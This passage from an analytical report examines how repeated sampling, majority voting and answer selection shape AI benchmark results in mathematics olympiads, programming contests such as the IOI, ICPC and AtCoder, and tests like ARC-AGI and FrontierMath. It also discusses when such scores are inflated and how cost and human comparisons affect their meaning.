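The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 doesn't fill the gap, because OpenAI had confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. The preview had been trained on ARC-AGI tasks and had more computation available per answer. Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* (2025), published the same month as the release, reports that the released version also scored lower on FrontierMath than OpenAI had originally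 stated. Less computation per answer and the change of model could each explain some of both drops.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, whether xAI or OpenAI appeared to be ahead depended on how attempts were counted. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3, in its reasoning mode, scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a set of questions only a week old, using a majority vote of 64 samples (labelled cons@64). xAI compared this with the score that o3-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model at its highest setting, got with one attempt per question. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures.

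| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | none given |

With one attempt each, o3-mini-high scores highest and Grok 3 lowest. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and about 9 to the smaller Grok model's, which reversed their order and put both above o3-mini-high's single-attempt score. The table has no voting score for o3-mini-high, and this gap matters most when comparing the companies. If voting over 64 attempts had added seven points to o3-mini-high's score, it would have tied with Grok 3.

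An OpenAI employee objected to the comparison on X. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI had copied OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had also mixed the two kinds of score in a chart, but Data Phoenix points out that the score from voting was for its older model, o1, and that the newer o3-mini-high still scored higher with a single attempt. OpenAI's chart therefore put the model it was promoting at a disadvantage, while xAI's chart favoured xAI's model. Others argued that a fair comparison must include the amount of computing used, since 64 attempts by one model may use more or less computing than one attempt by another.

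xAI did have evidence that didn't depend on voting. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, on GPQA and on a coding benchmark. The AIME 2024 result is the weakest of these, because models may have seen the questions during training. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to allow for differences in difficulty, and found that most models did 10 to 20 points better on the older one than they should have.

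MathArena, which supplied o3-mini-high's score, tests models on new competitions soon after they take place. On contests with short answers, it averages four runs per question and uses no voting. By late 2025, its table listed GPT-5 at 95.0% on AIME 2025 with one attempt, higher than Grok 3's score with 64 attempts. GPT-5 came out after the exam, so its training data could have included some of the questions. But it also averaged 91.3% over four contests, so a perfect selector could have added at most 8.7 points.

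### Many candidate proofs at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is harder to score in this way because contestants write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. Voting doesn't suit proofs, so a system that produces many of them needs a way to judge them.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) attributes Google's result partly to parallel reasoning, which it calls "parallel thinking". Google had also given this version of Gemini extra training in proving theorems, access to a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints about the IMO. OpenAI credited its result partly to giving the model more computation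 while it answered. Neither company disclosed how many lines of reasoning it ran, how it combined or chose among them, or what a single line would have scored.

Google and OpenAI both kept to the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session. This limits the length of a single chain of reasoning but hardly limits how many can run in parallel. On ARC-AGI, for example, o3 took about 11 times as long to generate about 170 times as many samples. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students', but Luong and Lockhart note that the coordinators did not review the system that produced them. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs.

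MathArena tested public models on the same six problems. For each answer it submitted, a model wrote 32 proofs. The same model then compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and human judges graded the winner. Each model did this four times per problem, so it wrote 768 proofs for 24 graded answers. GPT-5 had the highest average total, 16 points (38%), which was below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3 points and o3 averaged 7.

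It is hard to say how much the tournament helped, because MathArena didn't grade a random proof from each batch. One judge briefly looked through some of the proofs from before the selection, found many of them very weak, and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without it. For GPT-5, that would mean the tournament raised its score about fourfold. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* quotes an earlier finding by MathArena's organisers that the method almost doubled performance on another set of proofs. The doubling is the safer figure because it was measured.

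The gains were also uneven. GPT-5 averaged 6.8 out of 7 on problem 5 and zero on problems 2 and 6. No model earned a point on problem 6, although the six models together wrote 768 attempted proofs. Either none of those proofs was any good, or the models failed to select the good ones.

Other changes to the set-up mattered as much as the number of samples. Many candidates from Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025, were answers with no proof, though the tournament helped to filter these out. When MathArena repeated the test with a short prompt that xAI had used in training, Grok 4's score rose from 12% to 21% with the same tournament. Neurohive's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Achieved Gold Medal Performance at IMO 2025* describes a larger jump. The public Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 13.3 points in MathArena's tournament, solved five of the six problems when a group of researchers had it check its own work in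 several stages. One commenter quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* complained that the group had explained only the concepts behind its extra steps. Epoch AI hadn't checked the result in depth but found it entirely plausible, partly because experts rated the first five problems as unusually easy for an IMO.

So a low score with 32 samples did not mean that the model could not solve the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* makes a similar point about the March 2025 US olympiad. No model did well at first, but the available models already seemed to have much of what they needed to solve many of the problems.

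Google's and OpenAI's systems each submitted one proof per problem, so their 35 points are single-attempt scores for the systems, but not for the underlying models. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models would score in a single attempt.

### Parallel products and their ordinary versions

Companies also sell systems of this kind, and some can be compared with an ordinary version of the same product on the same questions. xAI described Grok 4 Heavy as several independent agents that work in parallel and then evaluate each other's output. According to Scientific American, Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%. Heavy also uses tools, so the fair comparison is with 38.6%, a gain of about six points. Tools account for most of its 19-point lead over Grok 4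 without them. At the time, a subscription with Heavy cost $300 a month, ten times as much as one with ordinary Grok 4.

xAI's results on the US olympiad are less useful. It reported 62% for Grok 4 Heavy, or about 26 points out of 42, using its own graders. The company told Epoch AI, which it had paid for an evaluation, that Heavy reliably solved three of the six problems and sometimes earned partial credit on the two hardest. Three full solutions are worth 21 points, so about five depended on partial credit, where graders are most likely to differ. Epoch AI's reviewer found a mistake in one of the two partial solutions and thought the other was weaker still.

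Epoch AI couldn't run Grok 4 Heavy through its own software because xAI offered it only in an app. The company suggested taking several samples from ordinary Grok 4 and looking at the best one instead. This approximates Heavy only if Heavy chooses among answers as well as the person picking the best sample.

In October 2025 Epoch AI tried three of these products on the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems it uses for testing. It entered the problems in the companies' web apps and graded the answers by hand. GPT-5 Pro solved six, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Grok 4 Heavy did worse than both. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro again, it solved six again, but not all the same ones, so a gap of one problem doesn't show which product is better.

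Before this test, models had together solved eight Tier 4 problems. GPT-5 Pro, a parallel system, solved seven of those eight across two runs, plus one that no system had solved before. But part of the improvement came from a newer underlying model, and part may have come from the app's web search and code tools.

GPT-5.4 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.4 are a closer match because they come from the same generation. On these 48 problems, Pro's score with one attempt equalled the ordinary version's pass@10. For a user without the answer key, Pro is therefore much better on problems this hard.

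### Perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad

AI systems achieved perfect scores at the maths Olympiad a year after their first gold-medal scores. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social media company, had done so. Huawei announced a perfect score for its Celia system in the same week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved a perfect score.

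InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the fullest account of the rules. The companies received the problems after the students sat the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules strictly forbade human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. In its statement, quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the company stressed that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the official judging process. The reported rules don't mention a limit on how many attempts a system could make internally before submitting. As in 2025, the official score is for a whole system that submits one proof per problem.

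Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures said that four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had scored 42 out of 42 without official grading. Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave the six IMO problems to eight models and had the proofs graded blind. Its article *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, scored 30 points in a run that cost 12 cents. The gold cutoff was 29, so another run could easily have fallen short.

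Cline's result still contrasts sharply with MathArena's 2025 test, in which GPT-5 averaged 16 points even though it wrote 32 proofs for every one it submitted, at a cost of about $50 for each set of six answers. The two years had different problems and graders, and Cline's agent can draft and check its work within a single attempt. But the gold cutoff was lower in 2026 than in 2025, when it was 35, which does not suggest that the problems had become easier. Improvements in models over that year seem to have raised scores more than selecting among 32 proofs had for the older models.

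### Little room left on the tests, and a different kind of selection

Repeated attempts can no longer add much on many of these tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026, up from GPT-5 Pro's 13% eleven months earlier. Whatever method produced that score, more samples could add at most two points. Full marks at the IMO leave no room for improvement. Measuring what voting or selection does for the strongest models now requires harder questions.

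OpenAI's largest set of results on unsolved mathematical problems involved selection among problems rather than among repeated answers to the same problem. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, which had a sign error, the next day. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*.

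The model mostly got one try at each problem, and the published results come from the problems where it found a solution or made some progress. This is selection across problems, whereas best-of-n makes several attempts at a single problem and so raises the chance of solving it. Publishing only these results makes the collection look more impressive, but it doesn't raise the model's chance on any particular problem. For a problem picked at random from the 4,000 beforehand, the chance of a solution or some progress was about 9%.

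The same number of runs could have covered 100 attempts at each of 40 problems. If the model had a 9% chance of success on every attempt at every problem, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on each of the 40. Its success rate would have been 100% instead of 9%, with the same model and a similar amount of computing, but it would have succeeded on only 40 problems instead of about 370. In practice, the chances vary between problems, and the model would probably have failed every attempt at some of the 40.

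To interpret the 722 manuscripts, readers need to know both that about 4,000 problems were attempted and that the model made full or partial progress on 372. That 9% rate is close to a pass@1, but it counts partial progress as success, which a benchmark would not. A single prompt from OpenAI may also have started many lines of reasoning inside the system, as it does in the parallel products. The model may still be able to solve some of the roughly 3,600 other problems. Most of them have had only one attempt, and even GPT-5 solved about 8% of the FrontierMath problems it had missed when it tried them a second time.

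## How much have repeated attempts raised competitive programming scores?

Programming contests let contestants submit a program, see how it scored during the contest and try again, whereas contestants at a mathematics olympiad hand in one proof per problem. An automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests, with limits on running time and memory.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, spread over two days. The organisers divide each problem into subtasks, some of which a slower or less general program can solve. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask, even if those results came from different programs.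 For humans and AI systems alike, an IOI score is therefore a form of coverage, with up to 50 submissions per problem and the contest's judge as the oracle.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is stricter. Teams of three university students have five hours, and a problem counts as solved only if the team's program passes every hidden test. Each wrong submission on a problem that the team later solves adds 20 minutes of penalty time. But penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems, so a stuck team loses little by trying again.

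Contests also suit repeated sampling because a system can test a program before submitting it. Problem statements normally include a few sample inputs with the correct outputs. A program that fails on these is wrong, although some wrong programs pass. The rules limit how many programs contestants can submit, but not how many they can write. A person has time to write only a few versions of each solution, while an AI system can write thousands and submit the most promising.

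### o1-ioi: 10,000 programs and 50 submissions

Google DeepMind's AlphaCode systems established the use of repeated attempts on Codeforces, a programming contest website. According to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), AlphaCode wrote about 100,000 programs per problem, submitted ten, and placed in the top 54% of participants. AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million per problem, also submitted ten, and placed in the top 15%.

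OpenAI entered a similar system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 IOI. It was a version of o1 with extra training on programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the system got from thousands of programs to 50 submissions:

1. It treated each subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 programs for it. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10,000 per problem, which would be several times fewer in total.)
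2. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, until it had 256.
3. It ran every candidate on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster. A thousand programs with the same mistake would then usually form one cluster, and the system could try one of them and move on.
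4. It ranked the clusters using a trained scoring model, the sample tests and the tests that the model had written. A cluster lost points each time the system submitted a program from it.
5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest. Once it had solved a subtask, it used that solution to reject candidates for any harder subtask that included the solved one.

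The correct outputs for the model's own test inputs were unknown, so clustering can only group programs that produce the same outputs. The ranking is then a guess about which group is correct.

With the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the students, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. OpenAI calculated that choosing the 50 submissions for each problem at random would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score would have been 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

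Only the 213 is a contest result comparable with a student's score. The 156 is an estimate of what o1-ioi would have scored under the same limit with a worse selection method. The 362.14 required 10,000 submissions, which no student had. It shows that o1-ioi had written programs worth a gold medal, but its selection method could not reliably identify them. That method recovered just over a quarter of the difference between the scores for random submission and 10,000 submissions.

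Much of the benefit of selection may come from simply rejecting programs that fail the public tests. In simulated Codeforces contests, this filter raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092. The full selection strategy raised it to 2214, so the filter accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained. Clustering and ranking may matter more at the IOI, where the problems are harder, but OpenAI didn't report the same breakdown there.

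### o3: testing within each attempt

OpenAI's next model, o3, reached a Codeforces rating of 2724 without the hand-built strategy. OpenAI also tested a later version of o3 on the 2024 IOI problems after the contest. This time it gave the model each problem whole, drew 1,024 samples, and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation, the same number of submissions a student is allowed. The model scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold.

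o3 learned during training to do part of the selection itself. Many contest problems have an easy brute-force solution, which tries every possibility. This is far too slow for large inputs but reliable on small ones. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a brute-force program as well, ran both on small random inputs and compared the outputs. OpenAI reports that this behaviour emerged from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, without anyone designing it.

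o3 does all of this testing within one sample, so a program may already have passed many tests by the time o3 finishes it. Checking against a brute-force program is also a better test than o1-ioi's clustering, because a correct brute-force program gives the right outputs. If o3 corrects most of its mistakes before a sample ends, the system needs fewer samples and a simpler way of choosing among them.

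That could plausibly explain the higher score, but o3 was also a stronger model in general, and it still drew about a thousand samples per problem. OpenAI changed the model, the number of samples and the selection rule together, so its comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Submitting the longest attempts doesn't work for every model. Samadi and colleagues tried a similar rule on the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. The model scored 277 points with this rule, compared with 300 when they submitted its programs at random.

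### GenCluster: gold with an open-weight model

Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA used gpt-oss-120b to test how much selection alone could raise a public model's score. Their method, GenCluster, follows o1-ioi up to the clustering step. The model then compares programs from different clusters in a tournament. Each cluster has ten matches against random opponents, and GenCluster ranks the clusters by wins.

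GenCluster scored 332.27 on the 2025 IOI with 50 programs per subtask. Its score rose steadily with 100, 500 and 1,000 programs, and reached 446.75 with 5,000, above the gold threshold of 438.3. GenCluster stayed within the limit of 50 submissions per problem in every test. Increasing the number of programs a hundredfold added 114 points, an average of about 17 points per doubling.

The large pool helped little without a good selector. The researchers kept the same pool of 5,000 programs per subtask and changed only how they chose submissions.

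| How the system chose its 50 submissions | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| The longest reasoning | 277 |
| At random | 300 |
| From the largest clusters | 300 |
| By a majority vote on the test outputs | 314 |
| By tournament (GenCluster) | 447 |

Choosing the largest clusters did no better than choosing at random, and voting did only slightly better. On problems this hard, the most common behaviour is usually wrong, as on questions C and D of the invented test.

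The evidence is weaker for the gold medal than for the overall trend. The medal score came from a single run and was eight points above the threshold. The researchers also compared versions of their method on the same six problems. When they picked each cluster's program for the tournament at random, instead of picking the one with the longest reasoning, the score was 406, below gold.

The method also used a lot of computation. The system wrote 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks across the six problems, or 195,000 in total. Generating them took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took about 7.3 billion more. OpenAI reported a much higher score on the same contest, 533.29, which would have placed sixth among the students, but it didn't disclose how many programs its system wrote.

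### Eleven right first time at the 2025 ICPC

OpenAI said that its system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It solved 11 of them on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest. The best human team solved 11 problems.

Repeated submission added one problem out of 12. With only one submission per problem, the system would have solved 11, the same number as the best human team. The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes of penalty time to a human team's total, but the penalty couldn't have changed who came first because no team had solved all 12 problems.

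As with the 2025 mathematics Olympiad result, this is a single-attempt score for the system, not for the models inside it. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both generated solutions, and the experimental model selected which ones to submit. Both could run their code. OpenAI said the system had no software built specially for the contest but didn't say how many solutions the models generated for each submission.

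Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems, enough for second place among the university teams. Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran tests, and then improved their solutions using all the agents' attempts. Lin and Cheng don't give the number of agents. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted programs were correct, but it didn't examine the system that produced them.

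### The 2026 contests

In 2026, AI systems beat the best human contestants at two more major contests. The better documented result is from NVIDIA, whose researchers ran a system called Ultra-CC during the IOI in August, before the problems became public. Ficek and colleagues report that it scored 535.4, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the top student score of 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) gives the same score for Xu. The system kept to the students' time limit, had no internet access and made at most 50 submissions per problem. But it was not an official contestant, and the IOI did not supervise the run.

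Ultra-CC wrote 1,800 programs per problem in five rounds. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 and submitted ten that differed from one another. It then gave the model the submitted programs' scores on each subtask, along with some of the programs, and asked for improvements. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs and ran them on test inputs the model had written to choose the final ten.

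Ultra-CC makes fuller use of the contest rules than o1-ioi, which used the judge's results mainly to determine which subtasks to stop working on and which candidates to reject. Ultra-CC also uses them to guide the next programs it generates, so its later samples depend on the earlier ones.

The researchers had tested an earlier version of the model on the 2025 IOI, which shows how much the rounds contribute.

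| Programs written per problem | Programs submitted per problem | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 304 |
| 200, in one round | 10 | 344 |
| 1,000, in five rounds | 50 | 502 |
| 200, in one round | all 200 | 505 |

If the model could submit all 200 programs, it would gain about 200 points over submitting a single program. Selecting ten to submit gained only 40. Four more rounds brought the score almost up to that of unlimited submission, but they raised the total number of programs and submissions fivefold, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of more attempts.

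On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program passed, the same model solved an average of 9.0 problems after one round and 9.6 after two, with no further gain. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail result gives the model too little information to improve on. The remaining problems may also have been too hard for it.

Ficek and colleagues repeated the 2026 IOI five times after the contest with the standard method, which generates 1,000 programs per problem instead of 1,800. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The live score of 535.4 falls within this range, so the extra 800 programs and the special final round may have added little. The lowest score was slightly below that of Xu, the best student, so the system was likely to beat Xu but not certain to.

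The other result came from the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an annual contest for 12 of the world's best competitive programmers in each division. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the seven-hour algorithm division, including two that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system scored 8,300 points and the runner-up scored 4,300.

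Resubmission mattered more in this contest than at the ICPC. After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems, D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. With one submission per problem, it would apparently have solved three problems. That would still have been a strong result, because no human had solved more than one problem by the two-hour mark.

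OpenAI hasn't given the exact number of submissions or samples. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at the company, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with "a small harness" for using more computation. He said OpenAI's system from six months earlier couldn't have solved most of these problems, which suggests that the result came mainly from a better model.

OpenAI also won AtCoder's heuristic division, where it had come second in 2025. The division's problems have no exact solution, and contestants compete to find the best approximation. The format allows resubmission, and in the ten-hour 2025 final, contestants could submit an improved program every five minutes, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*.

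### Are large sample pools still needed?

The number of programs behind the best-documented results has fallen a long way since AlphaCode 2, though not in a straight line.

| System | Contest | Programs written per problem | Submission limit per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 2 | Codeforces | up to 1,000,000 | 10 | better than 85% of participants |
| o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 10,000 or more | 50 | 213 (gold: about 360) |
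| o3 | IOI 2024 | 1,024 | 50 | 396 (gold: about 360) |
| GenCluster | IOI 2025 | about 32,500 | 50 | 447 (gold: 438) |
| Ultra-CC | IOI 2026 | 1,800 | 50 | 535 (gold: 361) |

Scores from different years aren't directly comparable because the problems change, but two of NVIDIA's systems attempted the same contest, the 2025 IOI. GenCluster needed about 32,500 programs per problem to reach 447 points. A year later, Nano-CC, a much smaller model that NVIDIA had trained for programming contests, averaged 468 points with 1,000 programs per problem and the same limit of 50 submissions. Better training and the use of feedback more than made up for generating about one thirtieth as many programs.

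Ficek and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on the 2025 IOI, and none earned gold with a single program per problem. The best, GLM-5.2, earned 66% of the points, or about 396, which is 42 short of gold. GenCluster scored less than that with 50 programs for every subtask, so a single attempt by a newer model can score higher than hundreds of attempts by an older one.

For the strongest closed models, the number of samples remains unknown, even where the system needed very few submissions, as at the ICPC.

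NVIDIA's preparations for the 2026 IOI suggest that a large pool of candidate programs was still useful. The researchers compressed Ultra-CC to generate text 3.7 times as fast so that it could write more programs within the time limit, even though this lowered the share of points it earned with a single program on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once to run the attempts.

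## Is a score built from many attempts inflated?

NVIDIA's Ultra-CC outscored the best student at the 2026 IOI under the same submission limit, so its score is a fair contest result. But the score is inflated as a measure of how the model does with a single program.

Critics say many-attempt scores exaggerate what a user gets from one request. Defenders reply that the score is fair if the system chooses its own answer, and that the question should be how much the answer cost to produce. More recently, some have argued that single-attempt scores are the misleading ones because they make AI look weaker than it is.

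### What a user gets from one request

Most people ask a model a question once and have no answer key, so GPT-5's single-attempt score of 29% on FrontierMath is a better guide to what they would get than its 46% coverage over 32 attempts. Many-attempt scores do the most harm in comparisons. For example, xAI's Grok 3 chart compared one company's score from a vote over 64 attempts with another's score from a single attempt.

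A pass@k score can also hide progress that a user who asks only once would notice. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepScaleR, a small open model, with the model it was built from. Extra reinforcement learning had raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points but pass@10 by only 0.2. Another model, S1.1-7B, improved more in pass@10, gaining 13.5 points over its starting model compared with 5.7 in pass@1.

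These are good reasons to publish pass@1. But a pass@1 score can also be inflated if it is based on only a few runs, and two papers from 2025 measured by how much.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small open models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because 30 independent questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, and the largest in their AIME 2024 results is 8.9. Other settings mattered about as much. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the computer cluster that ran the model moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points.

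Swings of this size can look like progress. The OpenRS developers reported that their small models gained 10 to 15 points over the model they started from. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model on AIME 2024, the original scored 28.7% and the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of those differences was statistically significant.

*Evaluation is All You Need* lists 64 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the same 30 questions. The worst run scored 20.0%, the best 43.3%, and the average was 31.2%. A developer who ran the test five times and published only the best run would report about 38% on average, which is seven points too high. The developer could still truthfully say that the score came from one attempt per question.

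The researchers found that the way questions were presented also affected scores. Changing the order of the answer options on GPQA Diamond, or the position of the right answer, usually shifted scores by more than 5 points. Models did best when the right answer always came first, which is where some open-source testing software puts it by default. Scores differed by up to 3.9 points between versions of AIME that handled the diagrams differently.

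The paper also gives a rule for the number of runs N that an evaluator needs:

N ≥ (z × s / ε)²

Here, s is the standard deviation between runs, ε is the margin of error the evaluator will accept, and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. The 64 runs have a standard deviation of just under 5.9 points, so a one-point margin requires about 93 runs. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions instead of 30, the four models in the calculation needed only 14 to 28 runs.

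Both papers tested fairly small models from early 2025, and the swings in score shrink as a model approaches a perfect score. Still, they show that making many attempts doesn't in itself inflate a score. Averaging many attempts gives the most accurate single-attempt score available. Crediting the best attempt at each question, or publishing the best run of the whole test, inflates the score.

### One answer from many attempts

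Voting and selection don't use the answer key, so a user can do them too. Products such as GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy do this for the user, who sends one request and gets one reply. On this view, the internal attempts are like a student's rough drafts, which an examiner doesn't count against the work handed in.

For a product on sale, this seems right. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is the best estimate of how often a subscriber would get a correct answer from one request on similar problems.

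The defence is weaker when nobody outside the company can use or rebuild the system. OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the preview that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so users couldn't have obtained that performance with any number of requests.

The other objection is cost, which evaluators now report more routinely. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, began reporting the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's model first on the index with 65 points, at an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. The model generated 275 million output tokens over the index, compared with a median of 72.8 million for similar models.

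A model can use a lot of computing without any voting, by reasoning for longer in each attempt, so limiting every model to one attempt is less neutral than it sounds. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost per task. A user could make six attempts with Sol for the price of one with Astra. Six attempts might not help much, especially on tasks where the answers are hard to compare, but a comparison based on one attempt each would give Astra over six times Sol's budget.

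The objection about cost also goes out of date quickly, since Sol came out only about two months after Astra. A method that is very expensive today may be an ordinary product a year later.

### Whether models get enough labour

Benchmarks often compare models with people who had far more time or money to spend. Joel Becker of METR and a co-author argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026) that ordinary scores therefore understate what AI can do. They propose giving models "adequate" labour, which means letting a model use tokens until its results stop improving or, where cost matters, until it has spent more than a person would need for the same task. The idea came partly from METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which extra attempts kept raising agents' scores after the staff expected the gains to stop.

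PaperBench is the clearest of their other examples. In this OpenAI test, agents try to reproduce 20 published machine-learning papers from scratch. People with machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long, and their score, not the agent's, was the best of three attempts.

On PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one processor to train a basic language model to do well on a given benchmark. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. The only human comparison is the versions trained by the basic models' own developers, at a cost several orders of magnitude greater. WeirdML, which has 19 unusual machine-learning problems, estimates that a person would need a few hours for each, or hundreds of dollars of labour. An agent's run costs at most a few dollars.

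The article doesn't measure how much these mismatches matter. Becker and the co-author expect recent models to do much better on WeirdML with a human-sized budget, possibly solving nearly all of it, but they report no run that tested this. On PostTrainBench, longer runs may score higher partly because an agent whose work is going well has more reason to continue.

A reader's comment under the article objects more generally that the returns to repeated attempts are logarithmic at best, so each further gain of the same size takes another doubling of attempts. Logarithmic returns don't make the argument wrong, because the gains can still add up when the human budget is a hundred times the model's, as it may be on WeirdML. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, which would add about 11 percentage points at the rate o3 improved on ARC-AGI-1. GenCluster's IOI score rose by 114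 points out of 600 when it wrote a hundred times as many programs. Neither rate necessarily applies to WeirdML.

Extra work also has to lead to a better submission. If an agent can see its score while it works, it can try several times and keep the best result without the evaluator's help. On a question like D in the invented test, the model would sometimes find the right answer but couldn't recognise it. The article says more tokens should help with large software projects that divide into parts, and with experiments that benefit from trying many options that take few resources to try, but it doesn't specify which tasks they don't help with.

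A coding score obtained on a low labour budget can understate what a model would achieve with a larger one. A coding score can also overstate how much of a model's work is usable. METR staff had earlier argued that maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

### Oracle, cost and human comparison

The three positions differ less when a report states, along with the score, whether an oracle chose the winning attempt, how much the attempts cost, and what the people in the comparison could do.

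o1-ioi's two scores on the 2024 IOI differ in the first. The critics are right about the 362 points, where the contest's judge would have done nearly all of the choosing, but the 213 points within the students' limit are a fair result.

But an oracle doesn't always make a comparison unfair. At the 2025 ICPC, OpenAI's system relied on the judge's verdicts to solve the hardest problem, but the human teams could also resubmit.

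Cost matters most in judging o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. No evidence suggests that o3 used an answer key, but each task cost about 900 times what ARC Prize had paid people. The score shows that the system could solve the tasks, though not at a price anyone would pay for such work. On PaperBench, the humans had the advantage of more time and the best of three attempts, so the two scores alone make the agents look further behind than the test showed.

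### What evaluators and developers report in 2026

Several independent evaluators, including MathArena and METR, report a model's average score across single attempts. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond 16 times on a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, whereas Anthropic had reported 65%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap, so differences between the two set-ups probably contributed.

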